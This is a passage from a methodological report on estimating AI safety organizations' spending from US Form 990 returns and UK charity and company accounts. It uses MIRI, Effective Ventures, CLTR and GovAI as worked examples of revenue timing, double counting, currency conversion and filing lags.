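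The program descriptions help an estimator decide how much of an organization's work concerns AI safety. But program costs are a poor substitute for total expenses because they leave out management and fundraising, which made up 23 percent of MIRI's spending in 2024. How an organization divides its costs between programs and management is also partly a matter of judgment. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2023* (2024) shows that MIRI charged more than half of its rent to research in 2023. The *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) shows that it charged $366,993 of its $404,842 rent to management in 2024. That change accounts for over a third of the rise in management costs between the two years.

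The lines within Part IX can shift in the same way. ProPublica shows MIRI's executive compensation rising from $1.31 million in 2023 to $3.13 million in 2024, but other salaries fell from $2.81 million to $1.17 million, so the two lines together grew by only 4 percent. MIRI had evidently moved many of its staff from the other salaries line to the executive compensation line. Such changes don't affect total expenses, on line 25.

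Net assets are a better guide than cash to how long an organization can keep operating. MIRI's cash fell by $6.1 million in 2024 but by only $6,317 in 2025, when it sold investments to pay its bills. Net assets don't always change by the difference between revenue and expenses, and Part XI lists the other changes. MIRI began 2024 with $19.66 million in net assets, spent $4.97 million more than its revenue, gained $0.56 million on investments it hadn't sold, and ended with $15.24 million. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, net assets also rose by $201,261 at the start of 2025 because a new accounting standard required MIRI to carry its cryptocurrency at market value.

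### What the schedules reveal and withhold

Charities use Schedule A of Form 990 to show whether they have broad public support, which usually means that at least a third of their total support comes from the public. A private donor's gifts count toward this share only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support over five years. For 2020 to 2024, MIRI reported $16.3 million in gifts, of which $4.4 million was above donors' 2 percent limits. The schedule therefore gives some idea of how much a charity depends on large donors, though it doesn't include their names.

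Schedule A lists five years of contributions, but its totals can be far too low. Under its instructions, charities leave out "unusual grants", which are exceptional gifts that would distort the public support test. MIRI's Schedule A shows $5.3 million for 2021, while ProPublica shows $25.8 million in contributions for the same year. An estimate based on the schedule would miss $20.5 million.

Schedule B gives the IRS the names of large contributors, but the public copy normally omits them. The copy of the 2024 return that MIRI posted has no Schedule B. MIRI names most of its largest donors on its website, without amounts, but three cryptocurrency investors who each gave at least $500,000 remain anonymous. Voluntary lists can also contain mistakes. The website dates one investor's gifts to 2018 and 2021 and another's to 2017, but MIRI's announcement of the 2021 gift dates that donor's earlier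 gift to 2017.

To subtract grants, an estimator needs Schedule I, which lists grants of more than $5,000 to American organizations, with each recipient's name, EIN and amount. It lists grants to individuals only by type. MIRI's $280,536 in grants in 2024 all went to individuals, with $161,478 in prizes and awards and $119,058 for research. None of this needs to be subtracted from MIRI's spending, because no other organization will report it.

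Schedule F covers activity abroad, usually by region and purpose, without naming the recipient. It includes payments other than grants. MIRI's only entry for 2024 is $117,221 for a contractor in North America who provided bookkeeping and other administrative services, and the same sum appears in the pay table for the chief financial officer. Schedule R lists related organizations and transfers between them, but it depends on how the filer answers the question about control, to which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answered "no".

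Schedule D is worth checking whenever an organization has an audit, because it lists the differences between the audited totals and those on the return. For 2024, MIRI started with audited revenue of $2,065,433, subtracted $558,101 in unrealized investment gains, and added back $27,581 in investment fees that the auditors had deducted from income, which gives the $1,534,913 on the return.

### Conditional and restricted grants

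Websites often show revenue first, but for organizations that depend on grants it is the easiest figure to misread. Recipients record unconditional grants as revenue immediately, and conditional grants only as they meet the conditions. A grant is conditional only if the recipient must overcome a barrier and the funder has a right to withhold the money or take it back. The barrier could be a measurable target or a rule that the grant covers only certain costs. A duty to send an annual report doesn't make a grant conditional, and neither do milestones if the funder must pay whether or not they are met.

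A restriction limits what the recipient can spend the money on, or when, but unlike with a condition, the money already belongs to the recipient. The recipient therefore records the income at once and reports the unspent part separately, as net assets with donor restrictions.

Suppose three laboratories each receive a $6 million grant for 2024 to 2026, and each spends $2 million a year. The first grant is unconditional, and the funder pays $2 million each January. The second has the same payment schedule but is conditional on yearly targets. The third has the same yearly targets, but the funder pays all $6 million at the start. All three laboratories meet their targets, and the figures ignore discounting.

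| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional grant: revenue | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional grant: net assets at year end | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional grant, paid yearly: revenue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional grant, paid upfront: revenue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional grant, paid upfront: liability at year end | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All three laboratories: revenue | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| All three laboratories: expenses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

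Combined revenue falls by 60 percent in 2025, although nobody has reduced any work. Both totals are $18 million over the three years, so the problem is timing. Cash is also an unreliable measure, because the laboratory that received everything upfront has $4 million in the bank at the end of 2024 but no net assets. It records the balance as a liability because it would have to repay the money if it missed its remaining targets.

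The balance sheet usually shows which kind of grant an organization has. The laboratory with the unconditional grant would report $4 million in pledges receivable at the end of 2024, and the same amount in net assets with donor restrictions. A large liability for deferred revenue or refundable advances suggests a conditional grant that the funder has paid early. A conditional grant that the funder pays each year does not appear on the balance sheet, so the estimator would have to look for it in the notes to the audit or in the funder's own records.

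### MIRI from 2021 to 2024

MIRI's returns show how much this can matter for a real organization. The figures below come from ProPublica's extracts of the returns.

| $ | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 25,771,321 | 1,598,557 | 1,200,992 | 595,907 |
| Total revenue | 25,558,423 | 1,906,891 | 1,863,044 | 1,534,913 |
| Expenses | 6,805,494 | 5,329,275 | 6,882,810 | 6,508,701 |
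| Net assets at year end | 29,612,703 | 23,759,962 | 19,657,902 | 15,242,215 |

MIRI's revenue fell by 94 percent between 2021 and 2024, while its expenses fell by 4 percent. Revenue alone would wrongly suggest that MIRI had nearly closed. Automatic summaries can make the confusion worse. Intellispect describes MIRI's revenue as showing "exceptional growth" up to 2021. For 2022, when revenue fell by 93 percent, it still reports "relatively stable growth" because it averages the change over eight years.

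The peak came from two gifts of cryptocurrency. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave another $4,378,159. The limit on the anonymous gift was a restriction rather than a condition, so MIRI recorded the whole gift in 2021 even though most of it was for later years.

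MIRI apparently recorded the tokens at $16,085,297, slightly more than they sold for. This is the sum of the $11,085,297 in time-restricted money it still had at the end of 2022 and the $5 million it could use over the previous two years, at $2.5 million a year. The recorded amount plus Buterin's gift is $20,463,456, exactly the amount missing from Schedule A. The tokens had probably lost $492,468 in value before MIRI sold them, which would account for almost all of the $495,133 loss on asset sales in its 2021 return.

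Recipients don't always record a multi-year grant in a single year, so an estimator can't assume that they book every large grant in full when it is announced. In its announcement, MIRI mentions an earlier grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020. MIRI's contributions from all donors that year came to $7.63 million, so it must have recorded part of the grant in another year, perhaps because that part was conditional or came under a separate agreement.

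MIRI had low revenue after 2021 but wasn't in financial trouble. At the end of 2021 its net assets would have covered more than four years of spending at that year's rate, and at the end of 2024 they would still have covered more than two. In its update at the end of 2024, MIRI explained that it hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and smaller research plans had made one unnecessary. It put its yearly expenses for 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million and projected $5.6 million for 2024. Actual expenses for 2024 were $6.5 million, so an estimate based on the projection would have been about $0.9 million too low.

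The expense figures in MIRI's returns can be checked against its audits. The two reconcile exactly for 2022 and 2024, and all but $7,132 of the difference for 2023 has an explanation.

| $ | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses in the audit | 5,361,805 | 7,100,262 | 6,481,120 |
| Donated office space, not on the return | −32,530 | −224,584 | 0 |
| Investment fees deducted from income in the audit | 0 | 0 | +27,581 |
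| Unexplained | 0 | +7,132 | 0 |
| Expenses on the return | 5,329,275 | 6,882,810 | 6,508,701 |

The 2024 audit gives a slightly different total for 2023, $7,076,706, because it deducts that year's investment fees from income too. An estimator who takes some years from audits and others from returns should expect small jumps like this and check them before calling them growth.

The difference is much larger for revenue. MIRI's audited revenue for 2022 was −$490,936 because the audit includes $2.4 million in unrealized losses on investments. The return leaves those losses out and shows $1.9 million. Donors gave $1.6 million that year, which neither revenue figure shows.

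Counting restricted gifts only when MIRI became free to spend them makes the spike in the revenue series smaller and moves it from 2021 to 2025, but doesn't remove it. In the audits, unrestricted income, including money released from restrictions, was $5.6 million in 2023 and $4.8 million in 2024. It jumped to $10.6 million in 2025, when MIRI could start using the rest of the anonymous gift, while expenses that year were $7.7 million.

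The choice between revenue and expenses matters less when several years are added together. From 2019 to 2025, for example, MIRI's revenue totaled $48.0 million and its expenses totaled $46.9 million (the 2025 figures come from its audit). For a single year or a growth rate, expenses are the right choice.

An organization's work can change even when its total expenses stay steady. MIRI spent $3.6 million on research and $0.2 million on outreach in 2022. In 2025 it spent $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach. This shift would barely affect an estimate of all AI safety spending, but an estimate of technical research spending would have to exclude more than half of MIRI's 2025 program spending.

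MIRI's audits also show that it holds restricted money for AI Impacts, the research group that reprinted Farquhar's estimate. In 2024 MIRI released $3,066,425 from restrictions, of which $2.5 million came from the anonymous gift and $5,400 from a fund for retraining people in AI safety. The remaining $561,025 was probably AI Impacts' spending. The same calculation gives $993,445 for 2023. An estimator who counted all of MIRI's spending that year and then added AI Impacts' own budget could count nearly $1 million twice.

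### Revenue that is not philanthropy

Even an organization with no multi-year grants can have revenue that donors didn't give. In 2024, contributions made up 39 percent of MIRI's revenue. Most of the rest came from dividends, interest and investment gains, with small amounts from book sales and office sharing. In 2025, contributions were half of the total, while investments brought in $1.8 million, book sales and royalties $377,593, and office-sharing fees $243,975. To measure what donors gave, an estimator should use line 1h of Part VIII, which adds up contributions, rather than total revenue. If the groups that paid to share MIRI's office also work on AI safety, the fees are in their expenses too, and a careful total would subtract them once.

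Ought's $8 million sale of its Elicit shares is an extreme case. On Form 990, such a sale belongs in the section on sales of assets, where the revenue is the sale price minus the value at which Ought carried the shares. The sale would add $8 million to Ought's revenue if it carried the shares at zero, but only $5 million if it had recorded them at, say, $3 million when it received them. In both cases, gross receipts would rise by $8 million and contributions wouldn't change.

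The buyer of the shares was investing, not donating. Donors had given about $10 million, by Chen's estimate, for Ought's earlier work, and a recipient-side estimate would already have counted that money as Ought spent it. Adding the $8 million as new philanthropy would show $18 million of spending when Ought had spent about $10 million. The proceeds could still pay for AI safety work later. An estimate based on expenses will include them if Ought spends them on its own work, and the recipients' returns should include them if Ought gives them away.

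The sale could also make Ought look like it is growing when it has few activities left. An estimator can avoid this mistake by comparing revenue with contributions and checking the number of employees in Part I. If revenue is several times contributions and the charity has hardly any staff, it has probably sold something.

### When expenses mislead

Expenses follow the work more closely than revenue does, but they are also incomplete. Form 990 excludes donated services and the free use of facilities, such as office space, from both revenue and expenses, while audits often include them. MIRI's audited rent, including the space it used for free, was $301,603 in 2022, $383,110 in 2023 and $404,842 in 2024. Without the donated space, it was about $269,000, $159,000 and $405,000 in those years. Rent without the donated space therefore rose by 155 percent in 2024, although the value of the offices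 MIRI used rose by only 6 percent.

Free computing creates the same problem, and can involve more money in technical research. Suppose a laboratory spends $1.2 million in cash and uses $300,000 in credits donated by a cloud company. Its return will show expenses of $1.2 million if it treats the credits as a donated service, or $1.5 million if it treats them as donated property, which also adds $300,000 to its contributions. A discount is even harder to see, because the laboratory may record only the lower price. An estimator can look for donated credits in the line for noncash contributions and in the notes to the audit. If the cloud company also counts the credits in its own safety spending, the total should include them only once.

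The cost of equipment and office improvements appears in expenses gradually, through depreciation. In 2024 MIRI bought $340,156 of fixed assets, mostly improvements to a rented office, but recorded only $32,332 of depreciation. In 2025 it bought $41,399 of fixed assets and recorded $142,947 of depreciation. Counting purchases instead of depreciation would raise MIRI's 2024 expenses from $6.5 million to $6.8 million and lower its 2025 expenses by about $0.1 million.

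For a laboratory that buys its own computers, the effect can be far larger. A $3 million cluster with a useful life of three years adds $1 million a year to expenses. If the laboratory instead rented $3 million of computing in the first year, it would report the whole amount as an expense that year. For most purposes depreciation is the better measure, because it spreads the cost over the years in which the researchers use the machines. Purchases are the better measure of how much cash a laboratory needs.

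A new lease can make an organization look as if it has borrowed money. MIRI's liabilities rose from $0.2 million to $1.3 million in 2024, but $1.1 million of this was future rent on its office, which accounting rules count as a liability. MIRI also recorded the right to use the office as an asset of almost the same value. Neither entry is spending, and the rent becomes an expense over the term of the lease.

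One-off losses can raise an organization's reported expenses even though it did no extra work. At the end of 2024, the improvements to MIRI's office still had a book value of $270,720. If MIRI had moved out then, it would have had to write off whatever it couldn't recover, and its reported expenses could have risen by as much as that amount. An organization that gives up on collecting a $1 million pledge may show the loss as an expense in its audit, though on its return the loss normally goes in Part XI. These losses reduce what the organization can spend in the future, but an estimate of the year's work should exclude them.

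Total expenses (Part IX, line 25), minus grants to other organizations and any large one-off loss, are the best starting point for most organizations. Other choices, such as whether to use the audit or the return and when to count equipment, usually matter much less than the choice between expenses and revenue. MIRI's 2024 expenses were $6.48 million in the audit, $6.51 million on the return, and $6.82 million with equipment counted when MIRI bought it. Its revenue on the return was $1.53 million.

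## Reading UK charity and company accounts

Several AI safety organizations work mainly in Britain, which has no single equivalent of Form 990. An organization's legal form determines which register holds its accounts, and its form and size determine how much detail they contain. Some British charities publish details that an American return leaves out, but a small company can legally publish too little for anyone to work out what it spent.

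### Two registers and five legal forms

The Charity Commission keeps the register of charities in England and Wales, and Companies House keeps the register of companies for the whole UK. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own charity regulators.

| Legal form | Register | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable company | Both | Accounts and a trustees' report |
| Charitable incorporated organisation | Charity Commission | The same, but smaller ones may use cash accounts |
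| Community interest company, which must serve a stated community purpose | Companies House | Company accounts for its size and a yearly community report |
| Company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders | Companies House | Company accounts for its size |
| Ordinary company with shares | Companies House | Company accounts for its size |

A charitable company is usually a company limited by guarantee that has also registered as a charity, and the two registrations can be years apart. OpenCharities' *Safe AI London Ltd* shows that the company behind the London Initiative for Safe AI became a registered charity in January 2025. Its company number is slightly lower than a number Companies House issued in June 2023, so it was probably incorporated around then. Its earliest accounts are therefore probably only in the company register.

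The smallest charities usually show only total income and spending. For larger charities, the checks on their accounts depend mostly on income, though large assets can also trigger an audit. The limits below come from *Changes to charity accounting and reporting* and ICAEW's *New financial thresholds effective 30 September 2026*. The new limits apply to financial years ending on or after 30 September 2026.

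| Rule | Old income limit | New income limit |
|---|---|---|
| An independent examiner must check the accounts | Over £25,000 | Over £40,000 |
| The examiner must have a professional qualification | Over £250,000 | Over £500,000 |
| The charity needs a full audit | Over £1 million | Over £1.5 million |
| A charity that isn't a company may use cash accounts | Up to £250,000 | Up to £500,000 |

Cash accounts list only receipts and payments, so upfront grants and equipment purchases count in full in a single year. *Shift to more proportionate accounting regime for UK charities* puts the number of charities that could newly choose this method at more than 5,130.

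Companies that aren't charities can publish much less. A company generally counts as small if it stays within two of three limits for two years running: turnover of £15 million, a balance sheet total of £7.5 million and 50 employees, according to Hawsons' *Companies House accounts filing requirements*. Nearly every AI safety nonprofit in Britain is small by this definition. Companies House's *Changes to accounts* lists what a small company must file: its balance sheet, the notes and, unless it is exempt, an auditor's report. Small companies can leave out the profit and loss account, which would show their spending, but larger companies must include it.

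The government had planned to end this option in April 2028, though small companies could still have kept their profit and loss accounts private, according to ICAEW's *Companies House* (2026). Companies House (2026) announced on 23 October 2026 that the government had paused this change. All companies will still have to file in a machine-readable format from April 2028, so estimators will be able to extract balance sheet figures automatically, as they already can from American returns.

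### How charities record grants from 2026

Larger charities and all charitable companies follow accounting rules called the Charities SORP. A new version applies to financial years that start on or after 1 January 2026, so the first full years it covers end on 31 December 2026. ACAT's *Charity Regulation Update* (2025) lists leases and the recording of income among the major changes.

The income change mostly affects contracts under which a charity sells a service. A charity that tests AI models for a fee will record the income as it delivers each promised part of the work. The test for grants and donations is largely unchanged. A charity records the money once it is entitled to it, will probably receive it and can measure it, so income can still jump in the year of a large grant, as it does on American returns. If a grant depends on performance, the charity instead records it as it performs.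 The lease change affects expenses slightly, because charities will record depreciation and interest instead of rent on most long leases, and these are together higher in a lease's early years.

### Effective Ventures from headline to project

Effective Ventures, the umbrella organization that housed 80,000 Hours, is a charitable company. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* puts its spending at £37.5 million in the year to June 2025, up 6 percent from the year before. But its spending on its own work fell by 35 percent, according to the figures in its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025).

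| £ million, year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expenditure | 35.29 | 37.53 |
| Loss in value of Wytham Abbey | 0 | −8.59 |
| Grants to institutions | −10.12 | −12.68 |
| Own spending | 25.17 | 16.26 |

Wytham Abbey is a conference venue that Effective Ventures bought in 2022 and sold for £6 million in November 2025. The £8.59 million reflects the fall in the building's value and did not fund any work. The drop in own spending is consistent with the fall in average staff numbers from 109 to 68 as projects left. Own spending in 2025 includes £0.76 million in grants to 224 individuals.

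The accounts also name many of the institutions that received grants. In the year to June 2024, for example, the Alignment Research Center received £173,196 and FAR AI, an American research nonprofit, received £78,717. Neither recipient's public return would normally show that the money came from Effective Ventures. The largest grant in 2025, £4.9 million, went to Giving What We Can's new British charity, which had just left Effective Ventures. Counting that grant as new funding would be the same mistake as counting the Alignment Research Center's transfer to METR as new funding.

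Effective Ventures' largest donor is named in the related-party note to its accounts. Open Philanthropy gave £14.4 million in 2024 and £7.1 million in 2025, or 47 and 63 percent of the donations and grants the charity received. The note covers these gifts because an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Effective Ventures' board. A charity without such a connection might not have to disclose similar gifts.

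The most useful page for sponsored projects is the statement of funds, which shows the restricted money held for each project. These were the funds most relevant to AI in the year to June 2024, the last full year before the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, became independent.

| £ thousand | Opening balance | Income | Spending | Transfers | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
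| 80,000 Hours | 6,139 | 4,342 | −4,394 | −9 | 6,077 |
| GovAI | 1,231 | 2,516 | −2,447 | −173 | 1,127 |
| Forethought, a research group | 1,025 | −148 | −600 | 0 | 277 |
| Non-Trivial | 194 | 1,045 | −556 | 0 | 682 |
| BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses | 82 | 481 | −539 | 0 | 24 |

Forethought's income is negative because Effective Ventures charges its projects for central services and records the charge as a reduction in the project's income, with a matching increase in its own general fund. Donors did not take their money back. The income column therefore understates what donors gave, and the spending column leaves out the cost of central services.

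Central costs were £6.2 million in 2024, or 36 percent of the projects' direct costs. Adding 36 percent to GovAI's spending would raise it from £2.4 million to £3.3 million. The second figure is probably too high, because central costs included £1.7 million in professional fees while the charity was dealing with a regulator's inquiry. An estimator could use the two figures as a range.

Excluding central costs, AI safety spending through these five funds was between £3.0 million and £8.1 million. The low figure counts only GovAI and BlueDot, and the high figure adds all of 80,000 Hours and Forethought and a quarter of Non-Trivial. 80,000 Hours accounts for 86 percent of the gap, so learning how much of its work that year concerned AI would improve the estimate far more than refining the figures for the other funds.

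The accounts also break down spending by activity, but this breakdown is less useful for finding a project. The next table compares it with spending from the corresponding funds in the year to June 2025, excluding the loss on Wytham Abbey.

| £ million | By activity | By fund |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 8.14 | 6.89 |
| 80,000 Hours | 5.45 | 5.06 |
| EA Funds and Giving What We Can | 9.98 | 9.86 |
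| All other projects | 0.94 | 2.69 |
| Central support | 4.43 | 4.43 |
| Total | 28.94 | 28.94 |

The totals agree exactly, but the activity breakdown puts about £1.75 million of the smaller projects' costs under the three large headings. GovAI's fund alone spent £1.40 million, more than the whole "other" line. An estimator who used "other" as the upper limit on spending by GovAI, Forethought and Non-Trivial would miss more than half of it.

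GovAI's £1.40 million also needs care, because the project left on 15 November 2024, four and a half months into the financial year. Spread over those months, the figure is 53 percent higher per month than in the year before. GovAI was hiring, which may explain part of the rise. The fund also ended at exactly zero, which suggests a closing payment to the new organization, although the list of large grants doesn't include one. The full-year figure for 2024 is a safer basis for an annual rate.

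### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's balance sheet

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks, is legally named Alpenglow Group Limited. Companies House's *Company Overview for Alpenglow Group Limited* lists CLTR's co-founder Angus Mercer as a director. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a summary of the company's filings, has no turnover figure and shows the following financial position.

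| | 30 November 2023 | 30 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £2.76 million | £3.84 million |
| Total assets | £2.81 million | £3.93 million |
| Total liabilities | £2.80 million | £3.93 million |
| Net assets | about £10,300 | £272 |
| Employees | 8 | 15 |

A nonprofit company's net assets are its reserves. CLTR's reserves fell by about £10,000, so it spent about £10,000 more than it recorded as income. Its total spending could have been £1 million or £10 million. The fall in reserves does give a minimum for spending, because recorded income is rarely negative, but about £10,000 is too low to be useful.

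CLTR had almost no reserves but held nearly £4 million in cash and had liabilities of about the same amount. It probably records unspent grants as a liability and counts them as income only as it spends them. If so, its reserves will stay near zero however much it raises or spends. The change in cash is more informative because it roughly equals the money received minus the money paid out. Both of the invented years below would fit CLTR's balance sheet, ignoring small items.

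| £ million | Smaller year | Larger year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Grants received | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Spending | −0.92 | −2.92 |
| Cash at the end | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Grants recorded as income | 0.91 | 2.91 |
| Change in reserves | −0.01 | −0.01 |

If funders' records showed that CLTR received £3 million during the year, its spending would have been about £1.9 million. This estimate depends on the funders' total, so it can't be used as an independent check on that total. The number of employees can narrow the range without using funders' figures.

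An estimator could misread Endole's labels for CLTR. Endole lists the accounts as "Total Exemption Full", but the exemption is from audit, and "full" doesn't mean that the public can see a profit and loss account. Endole also classes CLTR as micro, but a micro-entity has to stay within two of three limits (£1 million in turnover, £500,000 in assets and 10 employees), and CLTR exceeds the last two.

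### The legal forms of five organizations

| Organization | Legal entity | Legal form | Where its spending may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., with a UK subsidiary (15883729) | American charity; the subsidiary is a company limited by guarantee | Effective Ventures' accounts to November 2024, then the parent's Form 990 and the subsidiary's accounts |
| CLTR | Alpenglow Group Limited (12308171) | Company limited by guarantee | Nowhere, if it publishes only a balance sheet |
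| BlueDot Impact | BlueDot Impact Ltd (14964572) | Limited company, guarantee or shares unconfirmed | Effective Ventures' accounts to 2024, then its own |
| Apollo Research | Apollo Research AI Ltd (15289159), with a public benefit corporation | Limited company, guarantee or shares unconfirmed | Its sponsor's return until the 2026 move, then company accounts |
| ControlAI | Secure Future Research Ltd, with an American 501(c)(4) | Company limited by guarantee | Form 990 for the American part only |

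Legal names matter as much in Britain as in the United States. ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives the campaign group's registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd, and Idealist's *ControlAI* gives its legal form in each country. Searching for Apollo can lead to the wrong company. Apollo Research's *Terms of Service* gives its company number as 15289159, while CorpSignals' *Apollo Research Ltd* describes an apparently unrelated company, numbered 14070094, with £22,000 in cash.

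A company whose name ends in "Ltd" may be limited by guarantee, or it may have shares and be able to pay profits to its owners. Its incorporation document shows which type it is. The distinction matters less for Apollo than it once did, because Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, an American company that has a stated social purpose but can make profits. An estimator will have to separate any donations to Apollo from investors' money and product revenue.

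The date an organization forms a company is also a poor guide to when its money moves there. Companies House's *Company Overview for BlueDot Impact Ltd* dates the company to 27 June 2023, but Effective Ventures still recorded £539,487 of BlueDot's spending over the following year. An estimator who switched to the company's accounts at incorporation could miss that spending.

### Converting pounds to dollars

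Spending happens throughout a year, so an estimator should convert it to dollars at that year's average exchange rate. Cash and net assets are balances on a single day, so the rate for that day applies. In the year to June 2025, the pound rose from about $1.26 to about $1.37 and averaged about $1.29.

Effective Ventures' own spending of £16.26 million therefore comes to about $21.0 million. Converting it at the closing rate would give $22.3 million, overstating the spending by $1.3 million. Effective Ventures' net assets of £17.81 million come to $24.4 million at the closing rate.

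With two exchange rates, the dollar figures no longer add up. Effective Ventures began the year with £43.26 million, or $54.5 million at the opening rate, and its expenditure exceeded its income by £25.45 million, or $32.8 million at the average rate. That leaves $21.7 million, which is $2.7 million less than the converted closing balance. The difference comes from the pound's rise and isn't income.

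Exchange rates can also create false growth. If a group spent £2.5 million in each of the two years to June 2025, its spending would appear to grow from $3.15 million to $3.23 million, so it is best to calculate growth rates in pounds. When a funder publishes the amount of a dollar grant to a British group, that figure is better than one converted back from pounds.

Mixing up pounds and dollars causes a larger error. Effective Ventures once paid the University of Cambridge a grant in pounds that it had meant to pay in dollars, and the university returned £41,349. At about $1.26 to the pound, a refund of that size would fit a grant of roughly $200,000.

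### Combining British and American entities

When an organization has entities in both countries, an estimator should convert their expenses to one currency, subtract what each entity granted to the other, and add the rest. In the year to June 2025, Effective Ventures received £1,071,421 from its American affiliate and sent it £1,750,000. Adding the two entities' total expenses would count these transfers, about $3.6 million, as well as the work they paid for. The British accounts help because they name the affiliate, which Schedule F of the American return usually doesn't.

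An estimator also has to check whether one organization's accounts already include another's. Effective Ventures stopped controlling its American affiliate in December 2022 and says this is why its accounts no longer combine the two. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Effective Ventures Foundation* shows income of £140.6 million in the year to June 2022, which evidently includes the affiliate's. Adding the affiliate's own return for that period would count much of its money twice. Comparing that year with 2024 would also exaggerate the fall in the British charity's income.

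GovAI has the opposite structure. According to GovAI, the American charity is the parent and the British company is its subsidiary. Suppose the parent reports expenses of $6.0 million, including a $2.5 million grant to the subsidiary, and the subsidiary spends £2.0 million ($2.58 million). Their combined spending is $6.08 million. Adding the two totals would give $8.58 million because it would count the grant twice.

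The calculation changes if the parent has chosen to treat the subsidiary as part of itself for American tax purposes. Its Form 990 would then already include the British spending and show $6.08 million. Schedule R lists subsidiaries of this type separately, so readers can check there. Consolidated audited statements, if the organization publishes them, are even simpler to use because they already exclude transfers between the two entities.

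The subsidiary's accounts may not be enough to do this calculation for the real GovAI. Companies House's *Company Overview for Centre for the Governance of AI* shows that its first accounts cover nearly 17 months, from August 2024 to December 2025. As a small company, it could also leave out its profit and loss account. If it does, the parent's grant to the subsidiary is the best available substitute for British spending, and the estimator should leave that grant in the parent's total.

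## Dating the figures when filings arrive late

The latest returns that ProPublica shows for MIRI and METR cover 2024, although 2026 is nearly over. The delay between the end of a fiscal year and the public release of its figures is called the filing lag. Anyone estimating a total for the current year needs to know how long the lag is, which years it leaves incomplete, and how much guesswork goes into filling them.

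### From the end of the year to a public database

An American charity must file its return by the 15th day of the fifth month after its fiscal year ends, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. For a year that ends in December, the return is due on 15 May. Filing Form 8868 automatically extends the deadline by six months, to 15 November for that year. If the 15th falls on a weekend or holiday, the return is due the next business day, according to the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates*. Private foundations have the same deadlines, so a funder's return is due no sooner than a recipient's.

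The IRS then processes the return and publishes it in a monthly batch, which public databases copy. In 2025, the IRS split the November batch into four files and the May batch into two, while each of the other months had one file. An estimator who downloads only the first November file could miss many returns.

Britain has no automatic extension. A private company has nine months from its year end to file accounts at Companies House, and a charity has ten months to file with the Charity Commission. A charitable company has to meet both deadlines, so Companies House is the better place to look first. Accounts usually appear on both registers soon after they are filed.

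| Step, for a year ending 31 December 2025 | American charity | British charitable company |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 (Companies House) |
| Final deadline | 16 November 2026, with the extension | 31 October 2026 (Charity Commission) |
| Likely to be public | January to March 2027 | By November 2026 |

The American dates match those in *e-Filing*, a guide from the tax software company TaxAct. The January to March estimate comes from the filings described below.

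New British companies get more time to file, up to 21 months from incorporation if their first accounts cover more than a year. GovAI's British subsidiary, whose first accounts start in August 2024, therefore had until May 2026 to publish any figures for its first weeks of spending.

### The lag on real filings

AI safety organizations tend to use the whole extension.

| Return | Signed, or received by the IRS | Added to Cause IQ |
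|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2015 | 14 November 2016 | – |
| MIRI, 2018 | 13 November 2019 | – |
| Center for AI Safety, 2022 | 15 November 2023 | 9 January 2024 |
| MIRI, 2023 | – | 28 March 2025 |
| Epoch, 2024 | 17 November 2025 | – |

All four known filing dates are within two days of the November deadline. Epoch signed on Monday 17 November 2025, which was the last possible day because the 15th fell on a Saturday. The dates for MIRI come from Siviq's copies of its 2015 and 2018 returns.

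According to Cause IQ's page *Center for AI Safety*, the commercial nonprofit database added the Center's return eight weeks after the IRS received it, or just over a year after the fiscal year ended. Cause IQ added MIRI's 2023 return almost 15 months after the end of the year, which would be 19 weeks after filing if MIRI filed in mid-November again. These dates give upper limits on the lag between filing and public availability, since another database may have had the returns sooner.

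A recipient's return can still become public before the funder's. The Center reported $6,658,500 in contributions for 2022, which probably included the $5.16 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in November of that year. Cause IQ had that total by January 2024, but it didn't add the grant, which Good Ventures paid in 2023, to the Center's list of grants until July 2024.

The lag has been much worse in the past. In December 2022 ProPublica reported that the IRS was behind on releasing nearly half a million returns. The agency was short of staff after the pandemic and had moved the files to its own website, where it twice published nonpublic forms by accident. One search service, Open990, closed because of the delays. When the IRS resumed its releases, most of the new filings covered fiscal years 2020 to 2022, according to ProPublica. Anyone estimating the field's growth in late 2022 would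 have had trouble getting even the 2021 returns.

### Which years are usable in December 2026

| Spending in | American returns | British accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and earlier | Complete, apart from very late filers | Complete, apart from very late filers |
| 2024 | Nearly complete | Nearly complete |
| 2025 | Partial, with most November filers missing | Mostly complete for years ending in December, partial for others |
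| 2026 | Absent | Absent |

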